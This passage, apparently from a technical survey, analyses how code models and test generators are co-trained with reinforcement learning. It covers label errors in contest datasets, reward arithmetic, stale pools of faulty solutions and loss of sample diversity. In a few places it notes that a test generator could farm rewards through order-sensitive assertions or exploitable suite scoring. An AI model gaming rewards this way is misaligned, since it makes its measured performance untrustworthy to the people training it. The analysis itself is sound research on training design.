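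This arrangement depends on the reference solution being correct. If the reference for `threeSum` had the repeats bug, UTRL would discard the repeats test as invalid. Code-A1's repair step would do more harm by changing the test to expect the doubled triplet, so that every correct solution would fail it.

Code-A1's reference solutions may contain errors. Its training problems come from KodCode, which *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lists among the datasets whose problems, reference solutions and tests all came from language models. The Code-A1 paper, however, calls its dataset tests human-annotated. For their own dataset, He and colleagues collect up to eight human-written solutions per problem and keep the expected outputs only if two of the solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. This is a stronger check than trusting one program, although two programmers can still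 make the same mistake.

Even a perfect reference can make a correct program look faulty if the problem has more than one right answer. The `threeSum` statement doesn't specify the order of the triplets, but an assertion that compares two lists passes only if the order matches. A correct solution that orders them differently will fail any test with two or more triplets. A test generator could collect detection rewards from such a solution just by choosing inputs with many triplets. Dataset tests have the same weakness when they compare outputs exactly. He et al. found that 25.4% of the problems in their dataset need a special function to judge whether two outputs are equivalent.

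Forbidden inputs cause a similar error. Suppose the problem of finding the largest number allowed only positive numbers. A candidate that starts `best` at 0 would then be correct, but it would fail a test with only negative numbers, while a reference solution that starts from `numbers[0]` would pass. Xu and colleagues' proof for TCS assumes that generated inputs respect the problem's constraints, whereas the TCS reward only checks that the reference solution produces the expected output.

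### Labels from crashes

ACE doesn't use expected outputs. A single model alternates between writing programs and writing inputs meant to break them, sampling 16 of each per problem. The training software runs every program on every input and records only whether the program ends normally. An input counts as desirable if at least one program fails on it and at least one ends normally, and as undesirable if they all end normally. If they all fail, the input is discarded as probably invalid in the paper's text but marked undesirable in its printed algorithm. The model is then trained with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from outputs labelled good or bad without needing them in pairs.

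Checking for crashes is attractive because a crash on a complicated input is evidence of a bug even if neither the model nor any dataset test could supply the expected output. Huang and colleagues argue that tests with expected outputs become less effective once a coder is moderately good, because the model can reliably predict outputs only for inputs that the coder already handles.

But ACE's rule for inputs can't detect a wrong answer. The faulty `threeSum` returns the doubled triplet and exits normally. If the other 15 programs also exit normally, ACE marks `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]` as undesirable and trains the model not to generate it, even though it exposes the bug.

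The rule also doesn't identify which program is at fault when two disagree. On the forbidden empty list, only the correct version of `largest` crashes, so the empty list would count as desirable. Huang and colleagues say that they discard inputs that violate the problem's specification, so avoiding this error depends on how well that check works. Whether a program is faulty can also be unclear. In a sample of ACE's inputs, about 24% relied on unusual but allowed formatting, such as irregular spacing. A crash on one of those may reveal fragile input handling in a program whose algorithm is correct.

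ACE uses the dataset tests to detect wrong answers. To enter the coder's training data, a program must pass at least 80% of the dataset tests and survive at least 30% of the adversarial inputs. Like CURE, ACE therefore needs dataset tests but no reference solution.

The inputs seem to help the coder. ACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 32.4% to 37.5%, compared with 33.2% for the CURE model of the same size. When Huang and colleagues replaced the trained adversary with a random test generator, accuracy on CodeContests fell from 34.8% to 30.7%. (Their main results list the same full system at 46.7% on CodeContests, so the two tables aren't comparable.) These figures measure the coder's accuracy, not the share of faulty programs that the inputs catch.

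### How often are the dataset tests wrong?

Benchmark builders have worried about weak tests for years. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced the CodeContests dataset, estimated that extra generated tests and filtering had cut the dataset's rate of false positives (wrong programs that pass) from 62% to 4%. In 2023, Liu and colleagues, who built EvalPlus, pointed out the same problem in HumanEval and MBPP, two popular benchmarks with few tests per task.

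The 4% figure leaves out "slow positives", programs with the right logic that exceed the problem's time or memory limits. He et al. say that 46% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests are slow positives. The size of the labelling problem in CodeContests therefore depends partly on whether a slow program counts as faulty.

He and colleagues also ran the most relevant measurement, because it used programs written by language models. They took 1,253 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder and sampled ten programs per problem from each of three models. They compared the verdicts of the TACO and CodeContests tests with those of the official judge or the official tests. CodeContests has very few AtCoder problems, so they followed its published procedure to generate tests for those problems. The table gives the share of passing programs that were wrong, counting slow programs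 as wrong. "All levels" is an unweighted average over four bands of difficulty.

| Programs written by | TACO, all levels | TACO, hardest | CodeContests, all levels | CodeContests, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 39% | 82% | 48% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 30% | 66% | 38% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 37% | 15% | 42% |

On the easiest band, by contrast, no more than 10% of the passing programs were wrong for any of the three models.

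Much of this pattern follows from how often the coder is right. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that the original CodeContests tests reject 81.5% of wrong programs and that its improved tests reject 90.9%. Suppose a test suite rejects 82% of wrong programs and accepts 90% of right ones. If the coder is right half the time, 17% of the programs that pass are wrong. If it is right 5% of the time, 79% of the programs that pass the same tests are wrong. Co-training experiments use small models on contest problems, which puts many of their labels at the high-error end of this range.

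The table overstates the damage to CURE, though. Of the three models' wrong programs, 30% failed by exceeding the time limit. A slow program usually passes a small test, so it won't make a valid small test look invalid. But slow programs are hard to catch, because a model that writes its inputs out in full can't produce inputs large enough to expose them. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a graph with a million vertices. If the dataset tests include large inputs, the bug pool may contain programs that the test generator has no practical way to catch. TCS partly avoids this problem by keeping timed-out programs out of its buffer.

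The tests also reject correct programs. In He and colleagues' comparison, the TACO tests rejected between 21% and 25% of the correct programs from the three models, and the CodeContests tests rejected between 10% and 14%. The CodeContests+ researchers ran 1.72 million labelled human submissions to 10,166 problems and found more than 4,000 problems on which the original CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. They blame the lack of special output checks and test inputs that break the problems' constraints. About a third of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests broke those constraints.

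These results are hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' 10% to 14%. The most likely reason is that the two groups chose different problems and may have compared outputs differently. Problems in the CodeContests+ group of 4,000 are nearly useless for co-training with dataset labels, because almost every solution looks faulty. The filter that Xu and colleagues applied to TACO should remove most such problems, because it requires at least one solution to pass every test. That requirement doesn't by itself remove problems whose tests are too weak to catch a wrong program.

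Better labels probably improve the coder, but the evidence is thin. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same 5,000 or so problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own stricter tests. On 105 LiveCodeBench problems, single-attempt accuracy went from 38.5% before training to 37.0% with TACO's tests and 39.4% with the stricter ones. The gap between the two runs is about two and a half problems. The share of problems solved within ten attempts differed more, at 57.1% with TACO's tests and 64.8% with the stricter ones. Neither run trained a test generator, so these results don't show how better labels would affect generated tests.

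### Rediscovering the dataset tests

In CURE, ATGen and Stage 2 of TCS, every program in the bug pool fails at least one existing test, so the existing tests together have a detection rate of 100% on the pool by construction. A test generator can at best match that rate, even if it has also learned to find bugs that the existing tests miss.

For each program in the pool, the existing test that it failed is a known winning answer. TCS's ban on copied examples doesn't cover the hidden dataset tests, so a generated test identical to a hidden one earns the full reward if it breaks the candidate. The model can't see the hidden tests and has to work out the input and output for itself, so this isn't cheating. A model that can reconstruct a good test suite from a problem statement is useful, especially for new problems that have no tests yet.

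Still, a high detection rate on such a pool does not show that the generator finds faults the dataset's tests miss. Showing that would require programs that pass the dataset's tests but fail a stricter judge, and these pools exclude such programs. UTRL and Code-A1 can include them, provided that their reference solutions are correct.

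## Why does the test generator come to track the coder's current errors?

However a system labels its faulty solutions, the mix of bugs among them determines which tests earn the most reward. A test that catches a common bug rejects many programs, so it scores higher than a test that catches a rare bug, even if the rare bug is more serious. Training therefore pushes the test generator towards catching the errors that the coder currently makes most often. This follows from the form of the reward, and some arithmetic shows how strong the effect is, but the experimental evidence for it is much weaker.

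### The expected reward of one test

Suppose every faulty solution contains exactly one kind of bug. Let $s_b$ be the share of the coder's current faulty solutions that contain bug $b$, and let $c_b(t)$ be the probability that a valid test $t$ rejects a solution with that bug. On average, the test rejects this share of the faulty solutions:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(t)] = \sum_b s_b\, c_b(t)$$

The catch probabilities $c_b(t)$ depend only on the test and the bug, while the shares $s_b$ change as the coder learns. If the generator raises its chance of catching bug $b$ by 0.1, its expected reward rises by $0.1\,s_b$, so the training signal for each kind of bug is proportional to that bug's current share.

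Suppose a coder makes four kinds of bug, A to D, which account for 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of its faulty solutions, and every test is valid and catches exactly one kind. Raising the chance of catching A by 0.1 adds 0.06 to the generator's average reward, while the same increase for D adds 0.005, one-twelfth as much. A generator that always writes tests for A averages 0.60, while one that spreads its tests evenly over the four kinds averages 0.25.

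A generator that copied the coder's error proportions, with 60% of its tests for A, 25% for B and so on, would score about 0.44, which is better than spreading its tests evenly but worse than always testing for A. The reward therefore favors concentrating on the most common error over "tracking" in the sense of matching the coder's error distribution.

GRPO moves the generator in that direction gradually. If the generator starts with an even spread, the average score in a large group of tests is 0.25. Tests for A score above this average and become more likely, while tests for C and D score below it and become less likely. Tests for B score exactly the average, so their probability doesn't change at first. Once half of the tests target A and the rest are split evenly among B, C and D, the average rises to 0.37. Tests for B now score below average, so they become rarer even though B is as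 common as before.

Researchers usually add a training term to slow this narrowing. CURE (Wang et al.) penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, with a weight of 0.01. TCS (Xu et al.) omits that penalty but adds a term that favours varied outputs. Such terms can keep the generator producing some tests for rarer bugs, but they don't depend on what those tests catch.

### Where the simple model needs correcting

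Real tests can catch several kinds of bug at once. A test that catches both A and D would score 0.65 and beat a test for A alone. A long, varied input that caught three quarters of the programs with each kind of bug would score 0.75, and a generator that learned to write such inputs would be good at testing in general. Narrowing therefore depends on whether broad tests exist for a problem and whether the model can work out their correct outputs, which tends to be harder for complicated inputs.

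UTRL and TCS also give no detection reward for invalid tests, so the expected reward is the sum above multiplied by the probability that the test is valid. If only 40% of the generator's tests for A are valid, their average reward is 0.24. If its tests for B are always valid, their average reward is 0.25, so the generator gets more reward by targeting B. The generator therefore tracks the coder's errors only to the extent that it can write valid tests for them.

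The relevant shares are also those of mistakes that recur across the whole training set. In Code-A1, Wang and colleagues trained on 9,688 questions for 111 steps, with 256 questions per step, so each question came up about three times. That leaves the generator little opportunity to learn the typical bugs of a particular question, but it can learn habits that help across many questions, such as testing negative numbers or repeated values.

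GRPO also changes the shares by rescaling rewards within each problem. Suppose that 12 of 16 solutions to one problem have the same bug, and that only one of 16 solutions to another problem is faulty. A test that catches the first bug rejects twelve programs, and a test that catches the second rejects one. In CURE, these tests get the same advantage if all the tests are valid and the same fraction of tests for each problem catches the bug. A bug that is rare overall can therefore receive a strong signal if it is the only bug left in a problem that the coder mostly solves. Bugs that share a problem with a more common bug get a weaker signal.

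### Scoring tests singly or as a suite

A generator that writes several tests for a problem could cover all four bugs, but whether training encourages this depends on how the system combines the tests' results. The table compares three four-test suites for the example. "Scored singly" is the average reward when each test's reward is its own detection rate, and "scored by union" is the share of faulty solutions that fail at least one test.

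| Bugs targeted | Scored singly | Scored by union |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, A, B, B | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The two methods rank the suites in opposite orders. CURE scores each test separately, so it rewards repetition. UTRL scores a suite by the faulty solutions its tests catch between them. Lee and colleagues name this as one of the main differences from CURE. They want to train a model to write the best set of tests, not the best single test.

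The shares still affect the score under union scoring. Adding a test for B to a suite that already catches A raises the score by 0.25. A test for C then adds 0.10, and a test for D adds only 0.05. All the tests in a suite also share one score, so a suite that loses 0.05 by omitting a test for D can easily make up for it elsewhere, for example with a couple more valid tests. The generator therefore has only a weak incentive to cover rare bugs.

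TCS asks for one test per response, so it doesn't have to score a group of tests. Xu and colleagues call this their method's main limitation, since writing several tests at once would be more efficient. They kept to one because the obvious ways to score a group, such as counting the correct tests, are easy for a model to exploit.

Repetition is a problem for best-of-N selection, which Wang and colleagues use to derive CURE's reward. If all 16 tests are valid and target bug A, together they catch only 60% of faulty solutions. A solution with bug B passes every test and ties with the correct solution, and adding more tests for A would not change that. Yet the expected gain per test, $\mu$, is 0.60, and Wang and colleagues' theorem implies that a correct solution will almost surely outscore a faulty one when there are enough tests.

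With an even spread, $\mu$ is only 0.25, yet 16 tests drawn at random over the four bugs catch 99% of faulty solutions. The theorem gives the wrong ranking because it assumes that different tests on the same faulty solution have independent outcomes, but tests for the same bug all succeed or fail together. CURE's reward relies on the same assumption, so it favours the generator that would be worse at selection.

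The guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove for TCS doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on how often tests catch the hardest-to-catch wrong candidate. If a generator tests only for bug A, that rate is zero whenever some candidate has a different bug instead, and the guarantee no longer applies. But the rate appears only in their analysis of selection, and the training reward is still based on one program at a time.

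### Bugs that rarely appear

The expected reward is an average over many batches, and a rare bug is absent from most of them. A bug found in 1% of faulty solutions appears at least once among eight of them with probability $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%. In the other 92% of batches, a test that catches only this bug receives no detection reward.

Even when the rare bug appears, single-test scoring still discourages the test for it. Suppose five of the eight faulty solutions have bug A, two have bug B and one has the rare bug. A test for the rare bug scores 1/8, or 0.125, while a test for A scores 0.625. Unless most of the other tests in the group catch nothing, 0.125 is below the group average, so training makes the test less likely. Union scoring rewards the same test, because adding it to a suite that already catches A and B raises the suite's score from 0.875 to 1.00.

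With eight solutions per question and three visits to each question, as in Code-A1, the coder writes 24 solutions to a question over the whole run. Even if all 24 were faulty, a bug found in 1% of faulty solutions would have only a 21% chance of appearing among them. A bug that recurs across questions appears more often. One training step covers 2,048 solutions, so if all of them were faulty, a bug found in 1% of faulty solutions would appear about 20 times per step. The generator then gets regular practice on that bug, but it gets about sixty times as much on a bug found in 60% of faulty solutions.

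### Generators that read the program

The competition between bugs is strongest for the blind generators of CURE and UTRL, which never see the code. A generator with the candidate program in its prompt, as in TCS, ATGen and Code-A1, can write a different test for each bug, and its expected reward becomes

$$\sum_b s_b\, c_b(t_b)$$

where $t_b$ is the test it writes when the program in the prompt contains bug $b$. In the example, a generator that reads programs perfectly scores 1.00 with a single test per program. Learning to catch D no longer costs it anything on A, so common bugs need not crowd out rare ones.

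Out of 100 faulty programs the generator reads, though, 60 still have bug A and only five have bug D. And when the generator can't find the bug in a program, its best guess is still a test for the most common bug, as it would be if the program were hidden.

A different effect partly evens out the practice each bug gets. TCS writes a group of 16 tests per program, and a group gives no signal if all its tests succeed or all fail. If each test for a program with bug A succeeds 99% of the time, all 16 succeed in 85% of groups, so only about nine of the 60 groups for bug A still give a signal. If tests for bug D succeed half the time, practically all five of its groups do. The twelvefold difference in the number of groups therefore shrinks to less than twofold among groups that give a signal. This doesn't help with a bug that the generator never catches, because every test in those groups fails.

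Code-A1 strengthens the effect by updating only on the candidate whose suites vary most in reward. If seven candidates have a bug that the generator catches every time and the eighth has a rarer bug that it catches only sometimes, Code-A1 will probably choose the eighth. *ATGen* goes further and replaces a program once the current test breaks it, so bugs that the generator has already mastered become rarer in the pool. In these systems, the generator practises mainly on coder errors that it can't yet catch reliably. It still tracks the coder's errors, but it doesn't concentrate on the most common one, as a blind generator is rewarded for doing.

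Reading the program also helps with selection in TCS. The generator writes one test for each candidate, so a candidate with bug D gets its own test even if no other candidate has that bug. If all the tests are valid and every faulty candidate fails its own test, a correct solution always wins. Code-A1's generator reads the candidate during training, but Wang and colleagues hide the candidates from it during best-of-N selection, so it loses this advantage and has to rely on the general habits it has learned.

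### Matched and unmatched tests in TCS

Xu and colleagues say they want the test generator to follow the coder's "moving error distribution". TCS therefore limits its buffer to recent solutions and removes each program after using it in a prompt.

Xu and colleagues' most relevant experiment compares joint training with training on test generation alone. Both models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base. The researchers took solutions from the jointly trained coder, 16 per problem on TACO and 32 on LiveCodeBench, and selected among them using either that model's own tests or tests from the test-only model.

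| Solutions from the jointly trained coder | TACO | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 12.31% | 20.63% |
| Selected with the test-only model's tests | 18.79% | 25.94% |
| Selected with the model's own tests | 20.52% | 27.47% |

The model's own tests do better on both benchmarks, as expected if joint training matches the tests to the coder's errors. But the test-only model's tests provide nearly four fifths of the improvement over a single attempt, so at most about a fifth can come from the fit between the tests and the coder. The lead on TACO is about 17 problems out of 1,000.

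The lead also has a simpler explanation. The jointly trained model is a better programmer than the test-only model, which solves 7.85% of TACO problems in a single attempt. A model that understands a problem better should predict expected outputs more accurately, so its tests may be valid more often even if they are no better matched to a particular coder. Xu and colleagues also suggest that a stronger coder may produce harder bugs for the test generator to train on. That would improve the tests against other coders too.

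Running both sets of tests on the test-only model's solutions would help separate these explanations. The jointly trained model's tests should keep their lead there if they are better overall, but the lead should shrink or reverse if they are matched to their own coder. Xu and colleagues don't include this combination in their comparison.

They draw further support from a model trained on a fixed set of examples. They sampled programs from a 32-billion-parameter model, collected valid tests that exposed the wrong ones, and used these to train models with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. The test generator therefore practised on the mistakes of a different coder. Each model then selected among its own solutions with its own tests, with these gains over a single attempt, in percentage points:

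| Model size and benchmark | Fixed examples | TCS |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TACO | +5.69 | +8.21 |
| 7 billion, TACO | +8.40 | +11.26 |
| 1.5 billion, LiveCodeBench | +7.12 | +6.84 |
| 7 billion, LiveCodeBench | +12.53 | +11.76 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the better overall results of TCS to training on the coder's current behaviour. The TACO gains fit this explanation, but on LiveCodeBench the models trained on another coder's mistakes gained slightly more from their tests. The comparison is inconclusive because both the coders and the training methods differ, but it suggests that a test generator's tests can help select a coder's solutions even if the generator wasn't trained on that coder's errors.

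### An outside generator does worse

The gap is largest when Xu and colleagues use tests from CodeRM-8B, a separate test generator with 8 billion parameters. On TACO, selecting solutions with the 7-billion-parameter TCS model's own tests raises its accuracy from 24.09% to 35.35%, but selecting with CodeRM-8B's tests lowers it to 23.67%. On LiveCodeBench, the coder's accuracy rises from 37.03% with a single attempt to 48.79% with its own tests and 41.70% with CodeRM-8B's.

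Xu and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. CodeRM-8B starts from a weaker base model, it learned by supervised fine-tuning on tests from a larger model, and it never trained on this coder's failures. Only the third reason is about tracking the coder's errors, and the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other two.

The TACO result suggests that the main problem is invalid tests rather than poor targeting. A correct solution passes every valid test, so valid tests aimed at the wrong bugs would leave many correct and faulty solutions tied, but they wouldn't rank a correct solution below a faulty one. Selection with valid tests should therefore do at least as well as choosing at random. CodeRM-8B's tests did 0.42 points worse than random, probably because invalid tests cancelled out whatever the valid ones caught. That gap is only about four problems, so the evidence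 is tentative.

### Does Code-A1's generator fit its partner?

Code-A1 has the kind of cross-comparison that is missing for TCS. Working with 3-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues used tests from the generator before and after training to select among solutions from the coder before and after training. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

| Solutions from | Tests from the untrained generator | Tests from the trained generator | Difference |
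|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained coder | 65.13% | 65.82% | +0.69 |
| Trained coder | 67.45% | 67.81% | +0.36 |

If training had fitted the tests to the trained coder's errors, the trained generator should have helped more with that coder's solutions, but it helped slightly less. This is only weak evidence against tracking, because the trained coder makes fewer errors and so has less to gain. The generator's input also left out the programs, although it had included them during training. And the differences are tiny. On HumanEval+, one of the three benchmarks, the gain for each coder is a single problem out of 164.

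In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the candidate program from the test generator's prompt during training, and the 1.5-billion-parameter coder's average score after training fell from 56.95% to 55.00%. The drop is consistent with the idea that the generator uses the program to find the coder's current errors, but the experiment didn't measure which bugs the tests caught.

### What changed in the threeSum tests

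The tests for `threeSum` are an example of targeting. The coder's solution to this problem can return the same triplet twice. Before training, the test generator wrote eight fairly varied tests, including an empty list, a list with no matching triplet, and several ordinary lists, some with repeated numbers.

After training, all eight tests use repeated values. Five follow the same pattern: one negative number and a run of at least three copies of the positive number half its size, such as `[-4, 2, 2, 2, 2]` and `[-100, 50, 50, 50]`. The two tests that still miss the bug have too few repeats for both pointers to land on the same values again.

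The new suite is far better at catching this program but worse at catching some others, because it no longer tests an empty list or a list with no matching triplet. A solution that crashes on an empty list, or one that returns the nearest triplet when none matches the target, would fail the old suite but could pass the new one. Every test in both suites sets the target to zero, so neither would catch a solution that ignores the target and always looks for triplets that add up to zero, though the dataset tests would.

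The generator wrote repetitive tests despite being prompted not to, which is unsurprising because the reward favours them. The program fails six of the eight new tests, so its pass rate is 25%. A more varied suite with only one test that exposes the bug would leave the pass rate at 87.5% and earn a much lower adversarial reward.

Still, this is one hand-picked example, and the faulty program was in the generator's prompt. A generator rewarded for breaking that program should write tests like these eight, which target its bug. The example can't show whether the generator would also write eight tests with repeated values for a different `threeSum` solution, or with no solution in the prompt. Only that would suggest that the coder's recent errors had changed the tests the generator writes in general.

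None of these experiments directly measures how well the tests match the coder's error distribution. Researchers could measure this by sorting the coder's faulty solutions by kind of bug at several checkpoints, running the generator's tests from each checkpoint against every kind, and checking whether the catch rate for each kind rises and falls with its share of the faulty solutions. *LLM-Based Test Generation* recommends a related control, in which one generator trains on a fixed pool of faulty programs and another trains on a refreshed pool with the same budget. Without this control, it is hard to tell whether a generator benefits from following the coder's current errors or from seeing more faulty programs.

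## Why does the pool of faulty solutions go stale?

A pool of faulty solutions can go stale in two ways. If researchers collect the solutions once and store them, the test generator keeps earning rewards for catching some mistakes that the coder no longer makes. If the training software samples new solutions at every step, as CURE does, the bugs stay current but the pool covers fewer kinds of mistakes. It loses the ones the coder has stopped making, and it never included those that only other programmers make.

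### When the coder fixes its most common bug

In the earlier example, 60% of the coder's faulty solutions contain bug A, 25% contain B, 10% contain C and 5% contain D. If training eliminates A and the programs that would have had it are now correct, then 62.5% of the remaining faulty solutions contain B, 25% contain C and 12.5% contain D.

A generator that always tests for fault A now catches nothing in the code model's current solutions. But if the pool dates from before the fix, 60% of its programs still have A, so the generator keeps earning 0.60 and the reward doesn't push it to test for anything else. Refilling the pool at least exposes the problem, because the reward falls to zero.

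If all 16 tests in a GRPO group target A, they all score zero and the generator learns nothing from them. It can recover only if it sometimes tests for another bug. If 1% of its tests target B and the rest target A, about 15% of groups contain at least one test for B. When a group contains only one, that test gets an advantage of about +3.9, so recovery should be fast once it begins.

A generator that writes more varied tests adapts more easily. If 60% of its tests target A, 25% B, 10% C and 5% D, its average reward falls from 0.44 to 0.19 when A disappears. Tests for B and C score above the new average and become more likely. Tests for A become rarer, so the generator may eventually stop writing them.

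In UTRL, this could allow A to return, because the coder's reward comes entirely from generated tests. If no test catches A, nothing discourages the coder from making that mistake again. This is less likely in CURE and TCS, which score the coder on fixed dataset tests. Researchers would have to record which bugs the coder makes at each checkpoint to find out whether old mistakes return.

### Earlier designs: UTGen and Sol-Ver

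UTGen, the method in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, used a stored pool of faulty solutions. The researchers took Python problems and solutions from a public training set and asked the model they were about to train to write two corrupted versions of each solution. They then gave the model five attempts to find an input that exposed each corrupted program, and discarded the programs it failed to expose. The rest became about 30,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for each model of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

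UTGen has no partner coder, so its pool can't fall behind one. But its filter limits how hard the bugs can be. If the untrained model has a 5% chance of exposing a bug at each attempt, it misses that bug five times in a row 77% of the time, so most bugs this subtle never reach the training data. *ATGen* argues that fixed collections limit difficulty, and UTGen's filter lowers that limit further.

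*Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Sol-Ver the same month. Sol-Ver's data wasn't strictly fixed, though it is often grouped with these earlier designs. A single 8-billion-parameter model wrote both solutions and tests, trained on the results, and repeated the process for three rounds. If at least one solution passed all the generated tests for a problem, Lin and colleagues treated that solution and the tests as correct. Solutions that failed those tests became negative examples for the coding role.

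Sol-Ver didn't use those faulty solutions to train its test generator. For each accepted test, the negative examples paired the same input with other outputs the model had predicted. This taught the test generator to predict outputs correctly but didn't reward it for catching bugs.

On LiveCodeBench, the accuracy of the predicted outputs rose from 20.1% to 41.5% over the three rounds, but the share of flawed solutions that passed the tests fell only from 20.8% to 18.6%. This may be partly because invalid tests reject most programs, including faulty ones, so correcting them removes some accidental rejections. Lin and colleagues also took the flawed solutions from the original model, so the figures don't show how well the third-round tests caught the newer coder's bugs.

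### A refilled pool can run dry

Sampling from the current coder refreshes the pool only if that coder still makes mistakes. The table shows how often a batch of solutions to one problem contains no faulty ones, assuming the coder has the same success rate on every problem.

| Solutions that are correct | Average faulty solutions in 16 | No faulty solution in 16 | No faulty solution in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
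| 80% | 3.2 | 3% | 17% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 19% | 43% |
| 95% | 0.8 | 44% | 66% |
| 99% | 0.16 | 85% | 92% |

CURE samples 16 solutions per problem, so if the coder is right 95% of the time, 44% of batches contain no faulty solutions. Every test in those batches scores zero, so the generator doesn't even learn from them to avoid wrong expected outputs.

UTRL and Code-A1 reward validity separately, so their generators can still learn from such a batch, but only about validity. GRPO's normalisation makes this signal as strong as one from detection. As the coder improves, more of the generator's training therefore comes from batches that reward valid tests regardless of what they catch. This kind of reward pushed Liang and colleagues' model towards easier inputs. In Stage 2 of TCS, by contrast, only faulty programs enter the buffer, so a better coder just fills it more slowly.

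The 44% share of batches with no faulty solution is a minimum for a coder with an average success rate of 95%, because real success rates vary between problems, which raises the share. In the extreme case, the coder always solves 95% of the problems and never solves the rest, so 95% of its batches contain no faulty solution. The other 5% contain no correct solution, so CURE can't use them to check whether a test is valid.

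Most published coders are still far from this point on contest problems. Xu and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model solves 46% of problems at the easiest of TACO's five difficulty levels and 7% at the hardest. The shortage is already significant on simpler problems. The 4-billion-parameter CURE model solves 89.5% of MBPP problems in a single attempt, so if it were trained on MBPP, at least 17% of its batches of 16 solutions would contain no faulty ones.

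Fixing a common bug also doesn't make the rare ones appear more often. Suppose 20% of the coder's solutions were faulty before it fixed A, and D appeared in 5% of those, or 1% of all solutions. After the fix, 8% of solutions are faulty. D's share of the faulty solutions has risen to 12.5%, but it still appears in 1% of all solutions. A batch of 16 solutions still has a 15% chance of containing D, while the chance that it contains no faulty solution has risen from 3% to 26%.

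### The surviving bugs are harder to catch

When the coder's reward comes from generated tests, training removes the bugs that those tests catch and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose two bugs are equally common, and the tests catch the first 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time, for an overall detection rate of 55%. If the coder then stops making the first bug in four fifths of cases but makes the second as often as before, the detection rate falls to 32%, even though the tests are just as good. This could explain much of the drop in UTRL's detection reward after Lee and colleagues updated the coder.

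Scoring the coder on dataset tests has a similar effect. CURE rewards a solution for each dataset test it passes, so a bug that fails most of them lowers the coder's reward more than one that fails a single test. The bugs that remain are likely to affect only a few inputs.

The UTGen experiments show how much harder such bugs can be to catch. The researchers tested their trained 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of faulty programs and included the faulty program in each prompt. In the last column, a test counts only if it has both an input that exposes the bug and the correct expected output.

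| Faulty programs | Benchmark tests they pass | Input exposes the bug | Valid test catches the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, bugs added by people | 0% | 96.5% | 72.5% |
| MBPP, mistakes by language models | 24% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| MBPP, only programs that pass 50–95% of the tests | 75% | 42.0% | 20.2% |

The HumanEval programs solve different problems, so the fairer comparison is between the two MBPP sets. There, the share of bugs caught by a valid test falls by more than a third when the programs are nearly correct. Much of this drop is unavoidable, because a program that passes 75% of the benchmark's tests would fail a randomly chosen test only 25% of the time. The generator exposes these bugs 42% of the time, so it chooses inputs better than chance, but fewer inputs reveal the bugs.

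A larger generator does better. The trained 32-billion-parameter version exposed 70.4% of the bugs in the broader MBPP set and 56.1% of those in the nearly correct programs. A test generator that improves quickly enough could therefore offset some of the growing difficulty. But it would still need to encounter these bugs during training, and the coder produces fewer of them as it improves.

### The coder's samples become more alike

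Reinforcement learning can also narrow the pool by reducing the variety of the coder's programs. With a reward of 0 or 1, GRPO gives every correct solution to a problem the same advantage. An approach that produces most of the correct samples therefore gets most of the reinforcement, and rarer approaches tend to become even less common, even if they work. If nearly every attempt uses the same approach, the faulty ones will probably have similar bugs.

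*Beyond Pass@1* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers steadily lowers a model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible continuations. The model becomes more accurate on a single attempt but produces less varied answers, and this pattern isn't specific to code.

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on code in *Beyond Pass@k*. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of programming problems and sampled 200 programs per test problem. They compared the programs with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that is much less sensitive to renamed variables than a plain text comparison. When the reward depended only on whether each program was correct, variety fell in 57.2% of 2,745 before-and-after comparisons and rose in 36.1%. The average change was small, at −0.046 on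 a scale from 0 to 1.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a coder's samples more alike. When Le Bronnec and colleagues instead rewarded the model for getting at least one correct program in a group, variety rose in 66.9% of comparisons, by 0.123 on average. But CURE and TCS reward each solution individually, which is closer to the setup that reduced variety. TCS's extra term favouring varied outputs may counteract this.

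These measurements cover all the sampled programs, correct and faulty, so a drop in overall variety doesn't prove that the mistakes have become more alike. Suppose all correct solutions are identical and every faulty one is completely different from the rest. If the share of correct solutions rises from 20% to 80%, the share of identical pairs rises from about 4% to 64%. The JPlag score would fall from about 0.96 to 0.36, although the faulty solutions would be as varied as before. To measure whether the faulty solutions have become more alike, researchers would have to compare them separately.

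The loss of variety can begin before reinforcement learning. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports experiments in which a 3-billion-parameter coder received different amounts of supervised fine-tuning before training with GRPO. More fine-tuning raised the model's single-attempt accuracy before GRPO but lowered the best rate it later reached for solving a problem within ten attempts, from 80.6% to 48.1%. The paper attributes this drop to fine-tuning making the samples too similar, which left GRPO few differences to learn from. A coder chosen for its high initial accuracy could therefore be a poor source of varied bugs.

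Even a coder that keeps its variety covers only part of what other programmers would write. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) sampled 50 solutions to each of 1,000 problems from 24 models and compared them with human solutions using the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct solutions a set contains. The human solutions scored 14.27, while the most varied model scored 4.84 even though it had about twice as many samples. Pooling solutions from all 24 models was less effective than prompting a single model for variety.

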